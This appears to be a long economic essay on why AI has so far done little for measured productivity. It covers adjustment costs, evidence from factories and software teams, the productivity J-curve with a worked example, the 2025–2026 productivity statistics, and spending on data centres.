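In *Computers and Growth with Costs of Adjustment* (1999), Federal Reserve Board economist Michael Kiley used this model to explain why computers had done so little for American productivity. By the standard calculation, computers added 0.23 percentage points a year to the growth of business output between 1985 and 1998. When he allowed for adjustment costs, their contribution fell to between −0.14 and −0.29 points. Firms had been installing computers so quickly that the disruption more than cancelled the benefit. He did not conclude that they had made a mistake, since they could expect to recoup the cost later.

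Kiley had no direct measure of lost output, so he relied on a survey by the Gartner Group, a consulting firm, in which hardware made up 20 to 40 percent of spending on information technology. He treated the rest, which went on training, support and software, as the cost of adjusting to the hardware. That puts the adjustment cost at one and a half to four times the price of the machines. But software and skills last for years, so his figure mixes lost output with investment in assets and probably overstates the pure loss. His results implied that an extra dollar of computers was worth about $4.50 to a firm once installed, which he compared with the $5 to $20 that another study had estimated from stock prices.

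Kiley's model predicted that output per hour would grow by about 1.8 percent a year in the long run, compared with 1 percent in a forecast that ignored adjustment costs. The next few years fit his argument. US productivity grew quickly until the mid-2000s, and it kept growing when firms cut their spending on computers in 2001, as one would expect if installing them had been holding output back. Growth then slowed to well below 2 percent a year for most of the 2010s. Kiley's reasoning can explain a delayed surge, but the surge did not become the lasting faster growth he forecast. Cheaper and better chips could also explain much of the surge without adjustment costs.

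### Losses in American factories

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey about 28,500 plants in 2021 and combined other official records to follow about 55,000 firms from 2012. About 23 percent of plants used AI, mostly machine vision, AI-guided robots and software for forecasting or maintenance, all of it from before ChatGPT.

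McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI were slightly less productive than similar plants that used less. After accounting for size, management, other digital technology and many other factors, a difference of one standard deviation in AI use (roughly the typical gap between plants) was associated with 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP). When they instead compared each firm with its own past, between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2 percent.

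A third method gives a loss of 44 percent. It compares plants whose managers named a shortage of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. The plants without a shortage used only 0.08 of a standard deviation more AI, and the published estimates imply that their TFP was roughly 5 percent lower. The method attributes that whole TFP gap to the extra AI and multiplies it by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. If plants with AI expertise were less productive for any other reason, the scaling would magnify that error too. McElheran and colleagues tested for this among small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where expertise was not associated with more AI use, and found that it was not associated with clearly lower productivity either. Even so, the figure applies only to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise,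 about 3 percent of the sample, and not to manufacturing as a whole.

The same method indicates that plants that adopted more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that they were rearranging production. At plants more than 25 years old, managers also dropped useful routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of these routines explains about half of the productivity loss at older plants.

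The estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that AI raised productivity from the start at firms less than about 13 years old and lowered it at older ones, with larger losses the older the firm. The average firm in the sample was 25 years old. Losses were also smaller at firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets.

Over the four years to 2021, firms that had used one standard deviation more AI in 2017 grew faster by 0.8 percent in employment, 0.5 percent in sales and 0.3 percent in labour productivity. Economists call this pattern of early loss and later gain a productivity J-curve. But the 0.3 percent gain is less than a fifth of the earlier 2 percent loss, so the average adopter had probably not recovered its loss by 2021. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different measures of productivity and the later one leaves out firms that closed.

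### Software teams and the review bottleneck

Firms don't have to move a production line to adopt office software, so the factory losses may be a poor guide to the losses from adopting language models. Programming is a closer test, because firms adopted AI there early and programming tools record nearly everything programmers do.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used such records from 718 firms, covering about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI earlier with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Coding assistants, which suggest lines as a programmer types, had small effects. Agents, which carry out longer tasks with little supervision, led to 30 percent more lines written and 23 percent more pull requests, which are batches of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check.

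The firms did not finish correspondingly more work. Chen and Stratton found small increases in completed tasks and projects, but these could have been due to chance. For agents, they could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. The tasks had not become noticeably bigger either. Work was held up in code review, where colleagues took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap in a study of more than 100,000 developers. The latest tools produced 741 percent more lines of code but only 20 percent more software releases. However, lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and AI tends to write a lot of them.

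A review bottleneck is an adjustment cost only if it is temporary. Firms that hire reviewers or find a quicker way to check code will eventually get more of the gain. If people have to keep checking at the same rate, the 30 percent was never a gain in output, and a forecaster should start from a smaller gross gain.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told engineers to double their pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there and found that the firm reached the target in the tenth month. The paper attributes an increase of about 46 percent to the use of AI itself. Developers gained about 12 percent when they first used the tools and more as they kept using them, so the firm had no early slump, though the larger gain took months to arrive.

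Over the same period, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The firm coped mainly by letting software do the checking. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers undid changes no more often than before, which is encouraging but would not reveal faults not yet noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also did not measure how much the extra code was worth. The firm's spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, a running cost that a forecaster has to subtract separately.

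### Rework and abandoned projects

AI-written code often needs revision before people accept it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 84 percent of them, but 45 percent of those needed changes first, so about 46 percent of all the pull requests went in as written. Programmers also revise each other's code, so only the revision beyond what human-written code would have needed counts as a loss from using AI.

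Abandoned projects are a purer loss because they use up staff time and usually leave little behind. ITPro cites MIT research in which 95 percent of AI pilots failed to deliver productivity gains. That figure is a share of projects, not of spending, and a firm may still learn something from a pilot that brings no measurable gain. But failures can raise the cost of each success. If a pilot costs $50,000 and one in twenty works, firms spend $1 million on pilots for each one that succeeds. The task-based formula includes only tasks on which AI is profitable, so it leaves out the nineteen failed pilots.

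### What executives report

Surveys of whole firms should pick up these losses along with the gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives said it had made no difference to productivity over the previous three years. Most of those who had seen a change reported an improvement, and the average gain across all firms was about 0.3 percent. The executives expected a further gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected the most, at 2.3 percent.

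Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee. Disruption, checking and rework all reduce what a firm sells, so an executive who answers accurately has already allowed for them. The firm still has to pay for AI subscriptions out of those sales, so the 1.4 percent is net of adjustment costs but gross of the cost of the AI. It is also a forecast, and although these executives have predicted their own firms' sales a year ahead fairly well, few have experience predicting what a new technology will do over three years.

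The survey shows no general slump like the one in manufacturing, probably because most firms have changed very little. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, and consisted mostly of subscriptions. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most U.S. firms were using AI lightly or not at all. In the standard model, losses are small when a firm invests little, so small losses so far are weak evidence about what firms will lose if they reorganise around AI, as the larger forecasts assume they will.

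### What task-level trials leave out

The task-based forecasts take their labour savings from trials of AI on single tasks, and those trials include some of these costs. In the customer-service trial, output per hour reflects the time workers spent reading the AI's suggestions. The gain was also smaller in the first month than later, which reflects part of the cost of learning.

The formula also allows for work that AI leaves unchanged. Suppose coding makes up a third of the cost of a new software feature, and AI lets programmers write 30 percent more code per hour. Coding then takes 23 percent less time, and the cost of the feature falls by 7.7 percent. The firm can deliver about 8 percent more features for the same money, which is within the 12 percent limit that Chen and Stratton found. So a smaller gain in finished software than in coding does not by itself prove that task-based forecasts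 are too high.

Savings estimated from coding trials are too high if AI makes other tasks slower. If review accounts for a fifth of the feature's cost and takes a quarter longer because there is more code to check, the extra review adds 5 percent to the cost and the saving shrinks from 7.7 to 2.7 percent. A trial that times only the coding would miss this, because the extra work falls on someone else. It would also miss the output that a firm loses while it reorganises, the routines that managers drop and the projects that fail, because participants in a trial already have a working tool and a suitable task.

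The trials' age creates an error in the other direction. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews the main experiments and notes that all of them tested tools that complete text or answer questions, not agents that carry out a whole job. Forecasts built on these trials may therefore understate both what AI can now save and how much checking agents create for other people.

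### Better tools and new firms

Optimists reply that both problems will shrink, because AI can take over the slow steps as well as the fast ones, and firms that start out with AI have no old methods to disrupt. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, that researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks in software. The company that He and colleagues studied had already moved much of its reviewing to AI. AI use there raised the number of pull requests by 44 percent in newer code, but by only 12 percent in code from before 2022, a rise that could have been due to chance. The success of young manufacturers also fits the optimists' argument.

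There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that every new technology causes a slump at first. *Adjusting to a New Technology* (1999) shows that a technology requiring more training than its predecessor, as computers did, always slows the economy initially, while one requiring less can cause either a slump or a boom. AI may require less training than earlier technology in some jobs. In the customer-service trial, novices' productivity rose 34 percent, more than twice the average gain.

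New firms can lower the average adjustment cost only as fast as they grow. If AI-first firms produce a tenth of an industry's output and face no adjustment costs, the older firms still bear theirs on the other nine tenths. The evidence that small teams are ahead in using AI is also thin. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that software projects with one to five contributors averaged 50 agent-written pull requests in three months, far more than larger projects, but a few extreme cases pulled up that average, and the typical project had only one or two.

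Better tools can also add to adjustment costs, because a firm that has just learned one tool may soon have to learn another. The company with the doubling target introduced Claude Code around mid-2025 and had dropped Cursor, its earlier coding tool, by February 2026. If firms keep replacing their tools at that rate, these costs will recur for as long as AI keeps improving.

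## Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

AI yields little without complementary investment, which, unlike an adjustment cost, leaves a firm with a lasting asset. An insurer that brings AI into its claims department may spend a year rewriting procedures, cleaning up old records and teaching staff when to overrule the system. It then benefits from the department's new way of working for years, as it would from a new building. Economists call such assets intangible capital.

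In the national accounts, statisticians record the building as investment, so it adds to GDP in the year the firm builds it. They also record software and research as investment, but they treat most training and reorganisation, including the insurer's, as running costs. The insurer's staff worked as hard as ever that year, but part of what they produced is missing from measured output.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how this omission affects measured productivity. While firms build hidden capital, statisticians count the workers and machines involved but not the asset being built, so measured TFP growth is too low. Later the asset helps produce ordinary goods and services. Statisticians don't know about it and attribute the extra output to better methods, so measured TFP growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises,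 roughly like a letter J. True productivity need not fall at all in this model. American factories that adopted AI also followed a J-shaped path, but their early loss was a real fall in what they produced from given inputs.

### A numerical example

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year with a fixed number of workers and machines. In year 1, firms move some workers from ordinary production to redesigning work around AI. This costs $20 billion of ordinary output and creates hidden capital worth $20 billion. Firms invest $40 billion in each of the next two years and $20 billion in year 4, and then stop. Every $100 billion of hidden capital adds $20 billion to yearly output, starting the year after the investment, and we assume for now that it never wears out. Labour and machines are constant, so official TFP moves in line with official output.

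| Year | Hidden investment ($bn) | Hidden capital at start of year ($bn) | All output, including hidden investment ($bn) | Official output ($bn) | Official TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 980 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 1,004 | 964 | −1.6% |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 1,012 | 972 | +0.8% |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 1,020 | 1,000 | +2.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 120 | 1,024 | 1,024 | +2.4% |
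| 6 | 0 | 120 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.0% |

True TFP does not change in any of these years. People produce as much in year 1 as in year 0, and all the later increase in output comes from capital that firms paid for. Official figures nevertheless show a fall of 3.6 percent over two years, followed by a rise of 6.2 percent over the next three.

### The formula

Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error from ordinary growth accounting by adding hidden investment to output and hidden capital to inputs. In simplified notation, their result is:

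a − a* = (s × u) − h × (i − a)

Here a is official TFP growth and a* is true TFP growth, so the left side is the error. On the right, h is hidden investment as a share of all output, including the hidden part, and i is the growth rate of hidden investment; s is the share of all output that hidden capital earns, and u is the growth rate of the hidden capital stock. The first term makes official TFP growth too high because hidden capital produces output but isn't counted as an input. The second term makes it too low when hidden investment is rising quickly.

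In year 4 of the example, using shares from the year before, h is 40/1,012, or 4.0 percent, and s is 12/1,012, or 1.2 percent. The hidden stock grows by 67 percent while hidden investment falls by 50 percent. The first term is therefore 0.8 points, and the second is 4.0 percent × (−50 − 2.9) percent, or −2.1 points. Subtracting the second from the first gives an error of 2.9 points, which is all of that year's official growth. Only 0.8 points come from the capital's yield, and the other 2.1 points appear because workers are going back to ordinary production.

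To apply the formula to real data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have to change it slightly. Statisticians usually can't observe what capital earns, so they assign to recorded capital all the income that labour does not receive. Some of that income really belongs to hidden capital, which means official TFP already allows for part of its contribution. If hidden capital grows at the same rate as recorded capital, the corrected figure is:

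a* = (1 − h) × a + h × (i − k)

where k is the growth rate of recorded capital. Suppose hidden investment is 10 percent of all output, official TFP grows by 1 percent and recorded capital by 3 percent. If hidden investment grows by 12 percent a year, true TFP growth is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 percent, so the official figure is 0.8 points too low. If hidden investment shrinks by 5 percent a year, true growth is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 percent, and the official figure is 0.9 points too high. Official growth is too low whenever hidden investment grows faster than recorded capital and official TFP put together. A large amount of hidden investment does not distort the growth rate much if it is growing steadily.

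### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Nobody records hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from stock market values. If investors value a company at $300 million and its buildings, machines and other recorded assets would cost $200 million to replace, the other $100 million may be the value of its know-how and organisation. One company's share price is weak evidence, so they compared thousands of companies to find out how much more investors pay for a company that owns an extra dollar of some recorded asset.

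The data on research spending cover listed US companies from 1962 to 2017, with nearly 269,000 yearly observations. An extra dollar of total assets was associated with about one extra dollar of market value, as one would expect. An extra dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with $2.73 of market value in the simplest comparison and $1.51 in the strictest, which followed each company over time and treated past spending on sales and administration as a separate asset. If the excess over one dollar reflects unrecorded capital, each dollar of research comes with about 50 cents to $1.70 of it.

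*The Productivity J-Curve* has no comparable data on computers and software, so it takes a value from earlier research. In 2002, Brynjolfsson and two other co-authors estimated that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The standard error was $4, so their data are compatible with values from about $4 to $20. *The Productivity J-Curve* uses $10, which implies $9 of hidden investment for every dollar spent on hardware or software.

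| Recorded investment | Market value per dollar | True TFP level compared with official |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Estimated for each year | 1.6% lower at the end of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | $10, assumed | 3.2% higher at the end of 2016 |
| Software | $10, assumed | 12.4% higher at the start of 2017 |

Together, the corrections put true TFP 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes this total to hardware and software alone.

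Research has a lot of hidden capital but hardly any J-curve, because companies have invested in it at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the understatement and overstatement of productivity growth nearly cancel. Hardware went through more of the cycle. Companies cut hardware investment after the dot-com crash and again in the 2008 recession, and official TFP growth was slightly too high for parts of the following years. Software spending kept accelerating, which made official TFP growth too low by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year in the late 1990s and still by 0.3 points at the end of 2016. Twenty-five years after the software J-curve began, its rising phase had not yet made up for the earlier understatement.

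The total depends heavily on the assumed $10 of market value per dollar. If the figure were $2, hidden investment would be $1 rather than $9, and the software correction would shrink from 12.4 percent to about 1.5 percent. A different figure would change the correction's size but not its sign, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that hidden investment grows in step with recorded investment.

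Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more tentative about AI. US GDP grew by 2.72 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 but by only 2.17 percent from 2010 to 2017. On a GDP of $19.5 trillion, the difference of 0.55 percentage points is worth $107 billion. Companies invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, so hidden investment of $2.70 to $4.10 per dollar spent on AI would have been enough to account for the shortfall. The researchers call this plausible for 2017, given the much higher ratio for computers, but not for earlier years, when companies spent far less on AI.

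The calculation overstates AI's effect even for 2017, because it uses the level of hidden investment where it should use the change. Hidden investment, like adjustment costs, slows growth only while it is rising. To hold growth down by 0.55 points in each of eight years, it would have had to rise by roughly $107 billion every year. Still, the estimate suggests that AI spending was becoming large enough to affect the statistics, which fits the paper's overall conclusion that the effects were small but growing.

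### Consequences for forecasts

In the example, a forecaster who extrapolated from years 1 and 2 would expect AI to reduce productivity by nearly 2 percent a year, while one who extrapolated from years 3 to 5 would expect it to raise productivity by 2 percent a year. AI in fact raises output once, by a total of 2.4 percent, in return for $120 billion of investment. Forecasts based on the building phase are therefore too low, and those based on the later phase are too high because growth in those years depends on firms' earlier investment.

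The second warning may not apply to Aghion and Bunel, who took the American productivity boom of 1996–2007 as one model for AI. Official TFP grew by 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues' corrected estimate is 2.20 percent. Companies were drawing on earlier investment in computers, but they were also adding to it so quickly that the official figures missed more growth than they wrongly included. If that is right, a forecast modelled on the boom is already net of the cost of hidden investment and is, if anything, cautious.

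But the corrected figure depends on the assumption that hidden capital grew only as fast as recorded capital. Software spending grew much faster than other investment, so the hidden capital that went with it probably grew faster too. As an illustration, if hidden capital earned 5 percent of output and grew 5 points a year faster than recorded capital, true TFP growth would be 0.25 points lower, which removes nearly half of the correction. More of the boom's growth may have come from earlier investment than these estimates imply, though the growth gap would have to be larger than in this example to reverse the direction of the correction.

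Hidden investment affects forecasts in the same way as adjustment costs. A task-based forecast of the example economy would include the 2.4 percent gain but omit the $120 billion cost, which measured GDP over the whole period already reflects. NDP is no more informative than GDP here, because statisticians cannot depreciate an asset they never recorded.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the premium in share prices may reflect both know-how and the disruption a competitor would face in installing the same equipment. The two cannot be separated using share prices, so an analyst who subtracts hidden investment estimated from those prices should not also subtract an estimate of adjustment costs like Kiley's.

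### How a failed technology would look

The J-curve is perhaps too attractive an explanation for disappointing statistics, since productivity growth could be low with or without a J-curve effect. In February 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was everywhere except in the macroeconomic data. He added, "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI", and then immediately, "Maybe not", according to Ma (2026) in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

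Suppose the firms in the example make the same investments, but the redesigned work turns out to be no better than the old. Official output falls from $1,000 billion to $980 billion in year 1 and $960 billion in years 2 and 3, then returns to $980 billion in year 4 and $1,000 billion in year 5. Productivity slumps as before, then grows by 2.1 and 2.0 percent in years 4 and 5 because firms give up and put their people back on ordinary work. With a successful technology, growth in those years is 2.9 and 2.4 percent, so even the rising part of the curve is weak evidence of success. The lasting difference is that a successful technology leaves output 2.4 percent higher, but in a real economy that gain can be seen only by comparison with a no-AI path, which no one observes.

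Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a way of telling the cases apart earlier. They say a technology does not count as a general purpose technology (their term for one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions) unless investment in it generates substantial intangible capital. But they detect intangible capital through share prices, and investors can be wrong, so a fashionable technology that eventually fails would pass this test until share prices collapsed. Records of what adopters later produce are better evidence, but they take longer to arrive.

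The theory's formula limits what hidden investment can explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied it to the productivity slowdown after 2004, which many people hoped to blame on bad measurement. Official TFP growth fell by 1.23 points, from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017. Corrected growth fell slightly more, by 1.49 points, from 2.20 to 0.71 percent. Hidden investment had been raising true productivity before the slowdown as well as after it, so it could not explain the drop.

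### Know-how, market power and optimism

To turn share prices into quantities of capital, the model makes the strong assumptions that markets are perfectly competitive and that investors price companies correctly. Under these assumptions, a company is worth more than its recorded assets only if it owns other productive assets. In practice, it may also be worth more because it faces little competition and can charge high prices. Investors pay for those profits just as they pay for good organisation, so the regression counts market power as hidden capital even though it adds nothing to what an economy can produce.

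This is a serious problem for research in particular, because companies patent their discoveries to keep competitors out. It may be worse for software, where a product with many users is often hard to leave. The finding that investors value a dollar of total assets at about a dollar is some evidence that shares were not generally overpriced over these decades. But it doesn't show what causes the premium on technology, since market power and excessive optimism about technology would both raise that premium.

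There is also some evidence, though slight, that the premium reflects investor sentiment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the value of research separately for each year, their estimates varied a great deal. The know-how that accompanies a dollar of research could change over time, but it is hard to see why it would swing so widely. Interest rates may explain part of the movement, because investors value the same future earnings more when rates are low.

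Cause and effect are also uncertain. A well-run company may buy more computers than its competitors and have a higher share price. Its good management is real intangible capital, but if it existed before the computers, another dollar of computers will not create another $9 of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their coefficients as descriptions of how investors value companies, not as causal effects. The growth correction nevertheless counts $9 of new hidden investment for every new dollar of software. Together, these doubts make the 15.9 percent more likely to be too high than too low, although the method misses intangible capital unrelated to any recorded asset.

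### When know-how goes out of date

The example left out depreciation of hidden capital. Procedures written for one AI system may not suit the next, and staff who have learned to check for one kind of mistake have to learn again when the mistakes change. If the $120 billion of hidden capital loses a tenth of its value each year, firms have to spend $12 billion a year to maintain it, and official output settles at $1,012 billion instead of $1,024 billion, which halves the gain. If it loses a fifth of its value each year, maintaining it takes $24 billion a year, and official output is back at $1,000 billion.

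In the second case the investment was a mistake, and firms that foresaw this would have invested less or waited for the technology to settle, but they may find out only afterwards. The software company replaced one coding tool with another in well under a year, which suggests that some AI know-how is short-lived, though cleaned-up records and clearer procedures should outlast any particular model. No one has measured the average life of this capital for AI, so a forecaster who expects a large later boom is assuming that the capital lasts fairly long.

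Rapid progress in AI could also postpone the rising phase indefinitely. Measured growth rises temporarily when unmeasured investment slows, and companies have little reason to slow it while each new generation of models makes further reorganisation worthwhile. Software has followed this pattern since the 1990s. Official statistics could understate productivity for decades without ever showing the boom in the stylised curve.

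### The dispute over the 2025 and 2026 figures

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, director of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the Financial Times that the American economy was moving from the investment phase into "a harvest phase". Ma reports that the government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP appeared to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson as calling high output with less labour "the hallmark of productivity growth". He put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent, but said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that he also co-founded an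 AI consulting firm.

The official statistics supported his reasoning more than his figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that in March statisticians lowered their estimates of hours worked from mid-2024 onwards and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. But productivity growth for 2025 was only 2.2 percent. In November the Bureau revised it to 2.3 percent and growth in 2024 to 3.2 percent, so productivity growth had slowed in the year when the gains from earlier investment were supposed to begin. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 2.1 percent.

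| Year | Labour productivity growth | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 2022 | −1.5% | −1.1% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The labour productivity figures for 2023 to 2025 include the autumn revisions. The two earlier labour productivity figures and all the TFP figures date from March 2026. The TFP series comes from the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* page on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

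The pandemic makes recent productivity growth hard to interpret. Labour productivity grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year in 2023–2025, but including the fall in 2022 lowers the average to 1.5 percent, the same as from 2007 to 2019. Statisticians prefer to compare whole business cycles. In the current cycle, which began at the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, clearly faster than in the previous cycle but no faster than the average since 1947.

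The J-curve model is about TFP, which offers less support for a harvest. TFP grew by 0.8 percent in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows that its growth had slowed for two years running. Well over half of the rise in output per hour that year therefore came from additional capital and changes in the workforce. The autumn revisions raised output growth in both 2024 and 2025, so the slowdown probably remains.

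Investment data also suggest that American companies were still building rather than harvesting. Software investment grew by 11.1 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset, according to official figures cited by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Capital as a whole grew by 2.7 percent in 2025. If hidden investment has been growing as fast as software and makes up 5 percent of output, the formula from Brynjolfsson's own model implies that official TFP growth is about 0.4 percentage points too low. In a harvest phase it would be too high. The comparison is imprecise because the periods do not match exactly and much software has nothing to do with AI.

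Productivity data from particular industries are better evidence for his side. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. He acknowledged that earlier job cuts had corrected for excessive hiring in the pandemic, but thought that cuts during a boom implied a large contribution from AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) also found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though executives have an obvious reason to present their AI spending as a success.

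Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. Their assessment was published in November 2026 but mostly completed in June. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread. They still expect AI to have large and persistent effects, with most of the transition yet to come.

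Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, takes a similar view. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). By official figures, productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly 5 percent higher than it would have been at the previous cycle's growth rate, so by his estimate AI accounts for only about a tenth of that gain.

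Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have hired people to explore AI but have not yet benefited, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not adopted it to any significant extent. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it and gained a great deal. He expects the others to follow, and forecasts that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent a year, far short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. In an economy with this mix of companies, total productivity could change little while the first group's losses offset the third group's gains.

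Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical in the same article. He calculated that the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in 2026. In the official series, however, TFP grew by 1.5 percent in 2024 and accounted for about half of that year's rise in labour productivity. Mihov spoke in July, before statisticians raised their estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

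Brynjolfsson has bet that productivity growth will average 1.8 percent over the 2020s, according to The Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent for nearly seven years, so he would win if it averaged about 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade, which is slower than in the decade before the pandemic.

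## Data centres, chips and models that lose value quickly

Statisticians miss most of the know-how that firms build around AI, but they record data centres in full, as investment. A data centre therefore raises GDP even during construction. The equipment inside soon loses its value, which lowers NDP but not GDP. A forecast that depends on a lot of new computing equipment can therefore show much larger gains before depreciation than after it.

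### From building site to GDP

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a modern AI data centre costs $4.5 million per server rack, a cabinet that holds 72 of Nvidia's AI chips. The rack itself costs about $3 million, and the rest is its share of the land, building, electrical systems, cooling and other items.

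Only part of that adds to American GDP. Land isn't produced, so the $0.12 million spent on it doesn't count. If the rack comes from abroad, the $3 million import offsets the $3 million investment. The remaining $1.4 million raises GDP in the year of construction if American firms supply the building and its systems. Most servers are imported, largely from Mexico and Vietnam in 2025, and Asian factories make most of the chips. Part of a server's price pays Nvidia for designing the chips in America, and Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official figures may miss some of that income.

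Once the data centre is running, the computing it sells can also add to GDP. In October 2025, cloud companies advertised such a rack for rent at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and running it cost about $0.2 million. Computing sold to households, governments and foreign customers adds to GDP directly. So does computing that an AI company buys to train a model, because statisticians treat training as research and count research as investment. When an ordinary business buys computing as an input, total GDP rises only if the business produces more with it.

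Suppose the rack loses $0.75 million a year and is worthless after four years. If the operator then replaces it with one from an American factory, the new rack adds as much to GDP as an extra one would, although the data centre has no more computing power than before. In NDP, the depreciation of the old rack offsets the purchase of the new one.

### Spending and its share of growth

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used company filings to add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The 2026 figures are mostly the companies' forecasts, and the 2027 figures are the researchers' estimates. The researchers assume that AI capital loses 25 percent of its value a year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. The last two rows of the table apply those assumptions to the later years.

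| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending ($bn) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Depreciation at 25% a year ($bn) | 155 | 154 | 172 | 224 | 357 |
| Spending less depreciation ($bn) | 0 | 72 | 209 | 531 | 733 |

The comparison with GDP is loose, because the companies also build abroad and spend some of the money on other things. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, and much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries. On the other hand, the table leaves out smaller companies that spent about $38 billion in 2025.

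Depreciation is still low compared with spending because most of the equipment is new. If spending stayed at $1,090 billion a year after 2027, depreciation would pass $1 trillion by 2035 and eventually equal spending. Today's gap between GDP and NDP is therefore smaller than it will be once the stock of equipment stops growing.

Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimated AI's contribution by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports the results. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment contributed 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth before imports were subtracted and 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed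 0.73 points after 0.45 points were subtracted for imports, and the economy grew by 2.1 percent. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) gives 0.63 points out of 1.6 percent for the same quarter, probably because it uses a different release of the official data. In both versions, AI-related investment accounts for a little over a third of that quarter's growth.

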